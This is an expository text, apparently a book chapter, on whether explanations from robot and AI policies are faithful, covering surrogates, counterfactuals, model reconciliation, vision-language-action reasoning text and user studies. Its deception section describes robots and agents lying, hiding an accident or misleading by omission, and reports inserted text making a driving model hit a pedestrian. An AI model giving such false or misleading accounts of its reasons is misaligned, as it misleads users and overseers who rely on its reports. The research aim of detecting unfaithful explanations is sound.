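Developers usually judge a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original, but this measure can be misleading. Suppose the corridors are empty on 95% of the delivery robot's trips. A surrogate that always predicted the shortest corridor would match the robot on at least 95% of trips, and its explanations would never mention people. It would be wrong mainly when the robot avoided a crowd, which is when a bystander is likely to ask why the robot took the long way.

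Two models can also agree in single situations but behave differently over time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation (2026)* fits a decision tree to a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. In the same recorded situations, the tree's forces rose and fell with the network's. But the tree could choose only from a limited set of forces, and when it controlled the cart, it kept switching direction abruptly where the network pushed smoothly. An explanation that is true of the tree, such as that the force reversed because the pole had passed a certain angle, could therefore be false of the network.

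Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, tested whether a surrogate's agreement with the policy is a good guide to its explanations. They fitted two surrogates to the policy of a simulated four-legged robot. One adds corrections from each sensor to a regular walking rhythm, and the other combines many small decision trees. They then introduced sensor faults and used each surrogate to identify which sensor was causing the abnormal movements. They corrected that sensor's readings and let the original policy control the robot again. If the surrogate had identified the right sensor, the robot should have walked better.

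| | Fit to normal walking (R², maximum 1) | Faults identified, out of 37 | Successful walks, out of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 259 |
| Rhythm and corrections | 0.9766 | 27 | 429 |
| Decision trees | 0.9764 | 5 | 277 |
| Repair with the faulty sensor known | – | 37 | 451 |

The surrogates imitated normal walking almost equally well, but repairs based on the decision trees were not significantly better than no repair. The comparison slightly favours the first surrogate, because the researchers chose ten of the faults after seeing how well it did in early trials. It still identified 19 of the other 27 faults. The results come from one policy in simulation, and Ziegler and colleagues don't claim that even the better surrogate shows how the policy works internally. But the results show that a surrogate can predict actions almost perfectly and still be poor at identifying what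 influenced them, so an engineer has to test the explanation on the original policy by changing the input it cites.

### Impossible changes and correlated variables

A counterfactual explanation can be correct about the policy but irrelevant to anything the robot will ever do. The delivery robot's planner would have taken corridor B if the corridor had been only 4 metres long. The corridor can't shrink, but the statement does follow from the planner's rule. A neural network also returns an action for a 4-metre corridor, but if it was never trained on one, that action may be largely accidental.

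An accurate counterfactual is more likely to misrepresent the robot's rule when the software changes one variable and leaves everything that depends on it the same. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) states that the vast majority of programs that generate counterfactuals don't account for the causal structure of the world. An engineer can check a suspicious counterfactual by trying to produce the changed situation in a simulator, through events that could really happen, and then running the policy again.

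Even when an explanation describes a possible change, it can mislead if the variable it changes is only correlated with the one that matters. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents (2024)* describes agents that learned to play Pong, a video game based on table tennis. The agents won easily, and maps of what influenced their actions highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were aiming the ball past their opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, an agent that had been winning could no longer return the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are correlated, so the agent had apparently been using the paddle to judge where the ball was.

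The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle influenced the agent. The mistake was to assume that the agent used the paddle's position for tactics. A counterfactual explanation could cause the same misunderstanding, because "it would have moved up if the opponent had been higher" also sounds tactical.

The same paper mentions agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and headed for the end. The explanation that an agent went right to reach the coin would have fitted every training level.

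Engineers can separate the effects of two correlated variables by changing one while keeping the other the same. Suppose the lights in each corridor come on when somebody enters, and the delivery robot uses a neural network and a camera. The explanation "I avoided that corridor because there were people in it" would fit every ordinary trip, even if the network was responding to the lights. To find out which one it responds to, an engineer could show the robot a corridor that is lit but empty and one that is dark but occupied.

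### Mistaking the robot's rule for a fact about the world

A counterfactual explanation describes what the robot would have done, but people may also take it as a claim about cause and effect. Tešić and Hahn tested this in two experiments with 364 people in total. Participants had to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including having an advanced degree, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse.

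One group received no information from an AI system. A second group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. For each factor, everyone rated three things from 0 to 100: whether they expected people with that factor to earn more, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary.

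The explanations made people more likely to recommend that Tom act on the factors, but they did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, compared with the group that saw only the prediction. So people's greater willingness to suggest buying an office plant was not just a result of thinking that plants were a better sign of a high salary.

The effect in the first experiment was fairly small, and the researchers made up the factors and explanations instead of taking them from a real system. The explanations had no significant effect on recommendations about degrees or working in the public or private sector, perhaps because people already believed that both affect salaries.

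In the second experiment, some participants also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described those correlations rather than the causes of higher salaries. People who read the note with the explanations were no more likely to recommend acting on the factors than people who saw only the prediction.

No one in these experiments dealt with a robot, but a robot's explanation could cause the same confusion. Suppose the delivery robot learned its policy in a building where corridors with red doors were often blocked. It might correctly explain that it would have taken corridor C if A's door had been red. A building manager who took this to mean that red doors cause delays might have them repainted, which would change the robot's route without clearing any corridors.

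To check whether a listener has made this mistake, a researcher can ask what the robot would do if the door were red and, separately, whether the corridor would then be more likely to be blocked. The explanation answers only the question about the robot's behavior.

### What a short explanation leaves uncorrected

A short explanation may satisfy a listener only because the listener is wrong about something else. This can happen in model reconciliation, a method that assumes a plan is puzzling because the robot's model of its task differs from the listener's idea of that model. The robot explains the plan by correcting the listener's idea.

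Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define this precisely. Let *M_R* be the robot's model and *M_H* the listener's idea of it. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The robot's plan, π\*, is the best in its own model, but the listener thinks that a better one exists. An explanation is a set of corrections, *E*, for which

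*C*(π\*, *M_H* + *E*) = *C*\*(*M_H* + *E*)

All the corrections have to agree with the robot's model. After hearing them, the listener can no longer think of a plan that seems better than the robot's. The foil is therefore any plan the listener might have expected.

The book's example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block to another place, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who knows none of these facts about moving and tucking will think the robot doesn't need to tuck its arm.

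| Explanation | Corrections | What the person may still believe |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally complete | The arm must be tucked before moving. | The height of the torso doesn't matter. |
| Minimally monotonic | The torso must be low before moving, and tucking the arm lowers it. | Lowering the torso would be enough by itself. |
| Full | All three facts | Nothing false about these requirements |

The minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the plan look best. Here a single fact is enough, but only because the person doesn't know about the torso. If they later learn that the torso must also be low, they will think the robot has left out a step, because they still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

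A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is the shortest explanation after which no further true correction could make the plan look wrong. The software finds it by starting with the robot's full model and working out how many differences from the listener's model it can safely leave out. To find a minimally complete explanation, it instead starts with the listener's model and adds corrections until the plan looks best.

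Even the monotonic explanation leaves the person with a false belief. They now know that the torso must be low, but not that the arm must be tucked. Lowering the torso directly seems just as good to them as the robot's plan, so the robot's choice no longer needs defending. If they then drove the robot by hand, they might lower the torso, leave the arm stretched out and tip the robot over. No new fact about this plan would invalidate the explanation, but it would still be dangerous as a guide to operating the robot.

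People leave out information in much the same way. In one study that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, participants explained a plan to someone who might have a different map. When asked to give as little information as possible, they gave mostly minimally complete explanations.

Naming a foil can shorten the explanation further, because the explanation then only has to show that the plan is at least as good as that one alternative. A shorter explanation saves the listener time but may leave more of their mistakes uncorrected.

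A designer can check for such mistakes by adding the missing facts to the listener's model, separately and together, and seeing whether the plan ever stops looking best. For the Fetch driver, the designer would also have to check which other plans now look safe. Both checks depend on the robot's model of what the listener believes, which may be wrong.

### When selection becomes deception

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation (2017)* points out that a planner could give explanations it knows are untrue if its corrections no longer had to be consistent with its own model. Here, "knows" can mean just that the planner's model contradicts the explanation.

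In one example from the earthquake study, the searcher would have to list every place where rubble blocked the way to explain the long route truthfully. Saying that the door on the left was blocked would be much quicker and would also satisfy the teammate, but it would be false. Participants tended to accept this lie unless they knew that a human teammate would find out about it.

This is the easiest problem to detect for anyone with access to the robot, because they can compare the explanation with its model or log. A teammate who believed the lie that the door was blocked might later waste time going around it to reach someone on the other side. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that a robot may also be wrong about the benefits of a lie, because of a faulty sensor or something it overlooked. They think people might then judge it more harshly than if it had made an honest mistake.

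Sreedharan and colleagues also raise the broader argument that an explanation put together after the fact could count as a lie, because it describes a model the robot never used. A minimal explanation could count as a lie by omission, because it may rely on the listener's false beliefs to stay short. By this standard, the docking ship's tree and the one-fact explanation for Fetch would both be lies. They don't insist on this standard, and in the rest of their discussion they use "lie" only for information that the robot knows to be false.

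Every usable explanation leaves things out. Miller found that people want one or two of the many causes, and a complete account of even a modest plan would be unreadable. If omission alone made an explanation a lie, no robot could explain itself honestly to a person.

But this reply doesn't excuse every omission. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* describes a robot that solves a difficult mathematics problem with a complex formula and then explains the solution with a simpler figure. The figure helps the user understand the solution, although it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the robot had found it. Another robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and says it bought the new cup because the old one was dirty. That statement could be true, since the old cup may well have been dirty, but it hides the accident.

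*Confidently Deceptive (2026)*, a paper on language models, counts withholding information as deceptive only if the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. This test also works for robots, and it requires asking whether the false impression matters and whether anyone was trying to create or preserve it.

Whether the misrepresentation matters depends on the listener. The one-fact explanation is sensible for a passer-by who wonders why Fetch tucks in its arm, but it could be dangerous for somebody who is about to drive the robot. A designer can test for this by asking listeners to predict what the robot will do, or what they could safely do with it, in the situations they are likely to face.

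Deciding what counts as an attempt is harder, since a planner has no obvious intentions. *Truthful AI (2021)* suggests a way round this by defining a lie partly by how the system selected the statement. A lie, on this definition, is a false statement optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. The same approach can apply to true statements. Software that looks for the shortest sufficient explanation may preserve a false belief by accident, but software that looks for the explanation people are least likely to question tends to preserve false beliefs that make the robot look good. A designer who knows that the one-fact explanation puts drivers at risk, and keeps it because it leads to fewer questions, is deceiving those drivers.

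An accurate answer can still mislead. *Trilemma (2026)* studied AI agents that had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. Of the 135 agents pursuing one of the tasks, 41 made false claims. Another 66 misled people without making any specific false claim, so a check for false statements alone would have missed them. Some, for example, admitted that a person was badly unprepared for a job but presented it as a chance to grow.

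*Truthful AI* proposes asking follow-up questions to find out whether an earlier statement was misleading. Someone could ask Chen and colleagues' robot whether it would still have gone east if the southern route had been more flexible. They could ask the robot with the new cup what happened to the old one, and ask Fetch what else has to be true before it moves. These questions work only if the robot answers them truthfully, from its own model or records, and if the listener thinks to ask them. Someone who doesn't know that the torso matters might not think to ask, so Fetch would do better to say that its first answer was incomplete and offer the rest.

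## Robots that state their own reasons in language

Some robots give written reasons for their actions without being asked. They run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and text into the movements of a robot or vehicle. A delivery robot with such a model might write, "Corridor A is short and has only one person in it, so I will take A," before entering it. Love and colleagues had language models explain a behaviour tree after the robot had acted, but a VLA generates its text first and can use it to choose the action. The text could therefore be the robot's real reason or a commentary with no effect on its actions.

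### Writing before acting

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a robot arm to write out an "embodied chain of thought" before moving. The model restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current step, names a direction such as "move left", and then gives the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image. From a familiar camera angle, the arm succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for a similar model that wrote nothing.

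The robot arm was trained on explanations that an AI model wrote after the movements had been recorded. People had steered the arm by remote control, and nobody had recorded their actual reasons for moving it as they did. To produce the explanations, one AI model described each scene, another located the objects, and a program read the direction of movement from the arm's log. Google's Gemini model then wrote a plan and short justifications to fit.

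NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model designed to tie the text more closely to the action. The model writes a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck" and then plots the car's path for about the next six seconds. Each training sentence had to contain a decision from a fixed list and could cite only causes visible before the car acted.

Even so, writing the text first doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. If *o* is what the robot observes, *z* is the text and *a* is the action, the model works in two stages:

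π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = π(*z* | *o*) π(*a* | *z*, *o*)

The second stage receives the images as well as the text, so the model can choose the action from the images alone. The text and the action would still usually agree, because both depend on the same images. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that their model could generate one plan and carry out another, although they found that the text often correlated strongly with the action.

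### Editing the text or the scene

To test whether the text affects a robot's choice, an engineer can change the text and leave the images alone. For example, they could replace the delivery robot's sentence with "Corridor A is crowded, so I will take C." If the robot still enters A, the sentence probably didn't determine its choice.

The engineer could also erase the person from the camera images and let the robot write and act again. If the new text still mentions a person, it doesn't reflect what the cameras show. But if the text and the action both change, the engineer has to edit the text directly to tell whether the text changed the action or the images changed both.

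Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used both kinds of edit on driving models. They edited the text of four: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. There were five edits:

- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with meaningless characters of the same length.
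- **Swap:** insert a decision from another scene.
- **Mistake:** have a language model rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right.
- **Negate:** reverse the decision with a fixed template, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on.

Any change of wording might shift the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the effect:

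Δ = *d*(edited text) − *d*(paraphrase)

Here *d* is the average distance between the path the model plots with its original text and the one it plots with the edited text. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table shows each edit's effect as a share of that distance. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are datasets of recorded driving scenes.

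| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

Deleting the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the text made almost no difference, but all three changes of meaning changed its path. Alpamayo-R1 has the same design, but only the "mistake" edit had a strong effect on it. This difference may come from training, because Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning.

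Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text is only weakly coupled to the driving. That is fair for AutoVLA and ORION, but the scale may understate the effect on Alpamayo-1.5. A car that swerves right instead of left ends up a metre or two from its original path, while a car that can't see could go almost anywhere. A good driving model should also resist a sentence that its cameras contradict, so a weak reaction to false text isn't always a fault. Finally, *d* measures only distance, so it doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction described in the new text.

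For the scene edits, the researchers erased the object that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, from the images, along with its shadow and reflections. They prepared 425 such cases for AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new text no longer cited the missing object, so the text did depend on the images. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, yet its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues checked the cases by hand but don't report how many had such mismatches, so the example doesn't show how common they are.

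### Predicting an action without causing it

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited text with their paths. In scenes where a model wrote that it would go left or right, they checked which side its path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Ended on the stated side | Gap between typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
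| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's text was an excellent predictor of the car's path, but changing the text's meaning hardly changed the path. Both results make sense if something else determines both the text and the path, such as the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives. If the instruction is to turn left, the model may write "turn left" and plot a left turn without using the sentence to plot it. A passenger could still rely on the text to predict the turn, but correcting the text would probably not correct the turn.

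Alpamayo-1.5's text, by contrast, influenced the path more but predicted which side the path would end on no better than chance.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a similar split for speed in a driving simulator. ORION's text agreed with its action at least 74% of the time in every situation they tested, but the text's effect on its driving didn't come from what the text meant. They inserted a text that ORION had written before braking at every step of a drive along an empty road, and this shortened the distance the model planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

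Alpamayo-1.5's text agreed with its action less often, partly because the text still said to brake when the car was already moving very slowly. But the model responded to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and text that said to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These small changes accumulated, and when text about a stopped car was inserted at every step, the car had travelled 20 metres less than usual after about six seconds.

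The same influence can be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues put a simulated pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when it used its own text. With the pedestrian in the centre of the road, it crashed in three of four trials. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. The simulator's images differ from the real footage the model trained on, which may have made it rely on text more than it normally would. The researchers therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

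Evidence from more familiar scenes also suggests that Alpamayo-1.5 uses its text. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, left the driving model unchanged but added a second model that predicts whether a partly written text will turn out to be wrong and, if so, steers the choice of the next words. The share of accurate texts rose from 76% to 90%. On the 300 simulated drives that had gone worst without this help, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

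A model that reasons well in words doesn't necessarily drive accordingly. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions about cause and effect in traffic, such as whether a car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model got 71% right, and four did worse than chance. The paper also compared the paths that models plotted for such imagined changes with reference paths, and found no significant correlation between how well a model answered and how accurate its path was. Most models either overreacted to the change or plotted much the same path as before.

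### Small swerves on curved roads

Alpamayo-1.5's score of 71 out of 155 may be unfairly low, because Manalu and colleagues measured the car's position at the end of its plotted path. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge as a temporary shift to get more clearance, either within the lane or briefly across a line before returning. A car that nudges left around a truck may therefore be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path.

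The model also plots the path relative to the direction in which the car was facing at the start, so a bend in the road counts as sideways movement. The path has 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, and covers 6.4 seconds. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 64 metres. On a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, following the road alone would take it about

64² ÷ (2 × 500) = 4.1 metres

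to the left. If the car nudged one metre to the right and stayed there, it would still end up 3.1 metres to the left of where it had been heading. The test would then record that the car had contradicted its text, although it had done exactly what it wrote. If left and right bends are about equally common, a model that always carried out its nudges could score close to half.

The 7-metre gap between AutoVLA's endpoints is much larger than a nudge would normally produce, so many of its statements were probably about turns. Manalu and colleagues may therefore have compared one model's turns with another's nudges, and they don't report the two separately. That means the endpoint can't show whether Alpamayo-1.5 follows its stated direction.

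A better test would measure the car's greatest sideways shift from the centre of its lane. Researchers could also plot two paths in the same scene, one after the text "nudge left" and one after "nudge right", and measure the distance and direction between them. The bend would affect both paths equally and cancel out. The "mistake" edit already produces pairs like this, so Manalu and colleagues' data might be enough for this test.

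### Training a model to mean what it writes

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, base a definition of faithfulness on the idea of editing the text. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, *z*₁, then a justification, *z*₂, and then a decision, *z*₃, such as "yield" or "turn right". It is faithful if, when someone replaces any step *z_k* with a different one, *z′_k*, the change reaches the action only through the steps that follow:

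*p*(*a* | do(*z_k* = *z′_k*), *o*, *z*_<*k*) = 𝔼[*p*(*a* | *z*₃)]

The left side is the probability of an action after the replacement, given the images and the earlier steps. The right side averages over what the model writes next and doesn't include the images. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the images suggested going straight.

This definition is strict. A car that plotted its path from the words "turn right" alone couldn't follow the road, because those words don't include the position of the kerb. A more practical definition would let the images affect how the car carries out a decision, but not which decision it carries out.

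Foutter and colleagues considered it impractical to train a model directly on such interventions. Instead, they check whether five pairs of items are consistent:

- the images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

They argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness. If each step produces the next, a perfect judge should find all five pairs consistent, so an inconsistency means the text is unfaithful. But consistency isn't sufficient, because a model could write a coherent account while working out the path directly from the images. AutoVLA shows how this could happen, since its text and path usually agreed on the direction even though the text's meaning had little influence on the path.

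The argument for necessity also assumes that the model uses words in their ordinary sense. A car that turned left whenever it wrote "turn right" could satisfy the equation, because its text would fully control its path, but it would fail the consistency check. ORION's reaction to the word "depicts" suggests that this problem can occur in practice.

Rewarding a model only for good driving doesn't reliably improve its text. Foutter and colleagues had a person compare two versions of Alpamayo, before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. The later version often plotted a better path even where its text was no better. So they trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge the five pairs, and rewarded a driving model both for staying close to a human driver's path and for satisfying the critic. The table shows the results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on American roads.

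| Reward during training | Average path error | All five pairs consistent | Justification matches path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 | 28% | 43% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 | 43% | 59% |
| Path accuracy and similarity to expert reasoning | 4.28 | 58% | 65% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61% | 71% |

Pinocchio made the text considerably more consistent, but its path error was about 4% larger than when training for path accuracy alone. Gemini both supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from and graded the final results, so the trained model may have learned to match quirks in Gemini's judgments. However, those judgments agreed with the majority of four human judges on 87% to 95% of a sample, depending on the pair.

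Foutter and colleagues also edited 66 scenes to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. They counted how often a model mentioned the hazard in its text and changed its path because of it. The model trained with Pinocchio did best, doing both in only five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is two scenes.

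### Robot arms that follow their text

Robot arms provide some of the clearest evidence that text can control a robot. Zawalski and colleagues let a person interrupt their arm once per attempt with a comment such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the arm's chain of thought to fit the comment, and the arm continued from the new version. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 32% to 80%. The arm did better because the person supplied information that the model had missed, but that information could reach the arm only through the text.

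In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested another model, DeepThinkVLA, by making the text it writes before acting conflict with the person's instruction. In a simulated kitchen scene, they changed "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box" in either the instruction or the model's text, then measured how often the robot completed the original task.

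| Instruction | Text before acting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with the objects changed | 76.5% |
| Objects changed | Written from the changed instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects changed | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Correct text recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to a wrong instruction, and it helped on all ten tasks. Since all ten take place in the same scene, the robot couldn't tell from the images which task the person wanted. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but success remained 38 points below normal. They didn't test the wrong instruction with no text, so part of the recovery may come from removing misleading text rather than adding correct text.

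In an earlier test, another model, GraspVLA, reportedly followed its text even more closely. When its text and instruction described different tasks, it completed the task in the text 94% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

Karnik and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion about DeepThinkVLA. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, its gripper moved accordingly over the next ten steps only 9% of the time. It moved the opposite way 15% of the time and otherwise barely moved. This measure has a weakness similar to the endpoint test's, because the arm may need more than ten steps to reach a distant object before grasping it. Distance is a less convincing explanation for the release results, since the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened when the model wrote that it would release something.

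They also replaced the model's text over 100 attempts. The model succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text, and these differences were not significant. Changing the names of objects made no significant difference either.

The results may differ because the tasks differed. Trinh and colleagues found that changing the objects in the text lowered performance by 19 points on tasks where only language could identify the goal, but by just 3 to 6 points on three other sets of tasks, where the scene revealed more of the goal. If the images already show what to do, the robot has little need for its text. A test of faithfulness on one kind of task may therefore not predict the result on another, even for the same robot.

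### Self-explanations that help prediction

Language models also provide some evidence in favour of self-explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other language models then predicted how each one would answer a slightly different question, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

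gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

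But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model, which is a weaker requirement than Foutter and colleagues' definition. AutoVLA's text might well pass a similar test for left and right turns, even though the text had little influence on those turns. Mayne and colleagues also took their questions from tables of data, where two cases differ in one or two known features. Two of a robot's camera images can differ in thousands of ways that its text never mentions.

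### Robots that ignore a changed instruction

A robot's explanation may also cite the instruction it received, as in "I picked up the bowl because you asked me to." This claim is easy to test by giving the robot a different instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three VLAs for robot arms in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They kept the layouts of familiar simulated scenes but gave the robots new tasks that were possible there. They counted how often each robot did the new task and how often it did the one it had learned for that scene.

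| Model | Did the new task | Did the old task instead | Usual tasks with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 51.7% |

With their normal instructions, all three models completed more than 94% of their usual tasks, so they seemed to follow instructions. But the last column shows that two of them could complete most of those tasks with no instruction, apparently because they had learned which task belonged to which scene. Each new instruction that a robot ignores is a counterexample to the claim that it follows instructions, and ordinary tests would never produce one.

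The objects from the old tasks seem to be part of the problem. When Fang and colleagues removed them from one set of scenes, average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%. The robots did better when the language determined the goal. Only one set of the usual tasks shares a single scene, and none of the three models succeeded on that set more than about 10% of the time without an instruction.

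Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the influence of language without retraining the robots. Their method works out one action with the instruction, *a*_with, and another from the images alone, *a*_without, and then exaggerates the difference:

*a* = *a*_without + ω(*a*_with − *a*_without)

If ω is 1, the robot acts as usual. If the gripper would stay still based on the images alone, and the instruction moves it one centimetre towards the cup, then with ω = 2 it moves two centimetres. With the better of two versions of this method, π0.5 completed 21.7% of the new tasks instead of 13.2%, but it still did the old task 36.2% of the time.

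## Testing whether explanations help people predict the robot

An explanation can reflect a robot's real reasons and still leave people with the wrong idea of what it will do next. Engineers can compare an explanation with the robot by editing the explanation's text or changing the robot's surroundings, but they need a study with people to find out what listeners learn. The results of such studies differ on whether contrastive explanations help, partly because the studies measure different things.

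### Four things to measure

Suppose the delivery robot tells a bystander that it took corridor A rather than corridor C because A was shorter and had only one person in it. A researcher could then ask the bystander four kinds of question.

| Measure | Example question | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which of these two explanations do you prefer? | What people would choose to hear |
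| Trust | Do you trust this robot? | How willing people are to rely on it |
| Felt understanding | How well do you understand how it chooses? | How sure people are of their own idea of the rule |
| Prediction | Which corridor would it take if three people were in A? | Whether that idea gives the right answer |

Only the prediction question has an answer researchers can check by running the robot. The other three scores can rise without people getting better at predicting the robot. Conversely, Lee, Simmons and Admoni's tests and corrections improved people's predictions without significantly changing how well they thought they understood the robot.

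The other measures still matter. People may ignore an explanation they dislike, and someone who distrusts a good robot may switch it off.

### Designing a prediction test

A simple test for the delivery robot would work like this:

1. Everyone watches the robot make the same few trips. One group gets no explanations, a second gets contrastive ones and a third gets full ones.
2. The researcher takes the explanations away and describes new situations. Everyone predicts which corridor the robot will take and rates their confidence.
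3. The researcher runs the robot in those situations and scores the predictions.

The group without explanations is essential because people also learn from watching. *RACCER* (2023) includes a user study in which people saw two agents act in ten situations each. The study compared how well two kinds of counterfactual explanation helped them understand the agents' behaviour. Such a comparison can show which kind works better, but measuring how much either kind adds requires a group that sees only the actions.

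Researchers may also want to add a group that gets an empty explanation, such as "I took corridor A because it was the best one for this delivery." If this raises people's ratings as much as a real explanation does, the ratings don't depend on what the explanation contains.

Plausible rules should lead to different choices in the new situations. Suppose the corridors are empty in 16 of the 20 test situations, and crowds make the robot take a longer corridor in the other four. Someone who thinks the robot always takes the shortest corridor would still score 80%, much like the surrogate that ignored people but matched the robot on most trips. Even a perfect explanation could raise that score by only 20 percentage points, so the researcher should report the four crowded situations separately.

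### Trust in robots that don't deserve it

Higher trust is a good result only if the robot deserves it. Suppose half the robots in a study are faulty, and people without explanations accept 60% of the plans from both good and faulty robots. They are right half the time, because they accept 60% of the good plans and reject 40% of the bad ones. If an explanation raises acceptance to 80% for both kinds of robot, it will look successful in a trust survey. But people are still right only half the time, because they now accept 80% of the good plans and reject 20% of the bad ones. If the study had used only good robots, correct decisions would have risen from 60% to 80%.

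In one of the studies in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, 27 people each saw 12 maps and judged a robot's plans after reading corrections to their own map. They overwhelmingly reached the right conclusion. But for two of the three kinds of explanation, the right conclusion was that the plan was the best possible, so a person who always believed the robot would have done very well.

Sukkerd and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested their explanations of trade-offs. They gave each participant priorities in dollars, such as $1 for every second of travel, with further prices for collisions and intruding on private areas. The participant then judged whether a robot's planned route was the best one available by those priorities. The route was the best in half of the scenarios, but in the rest the robot had planned with different priorities, so a better route existed.

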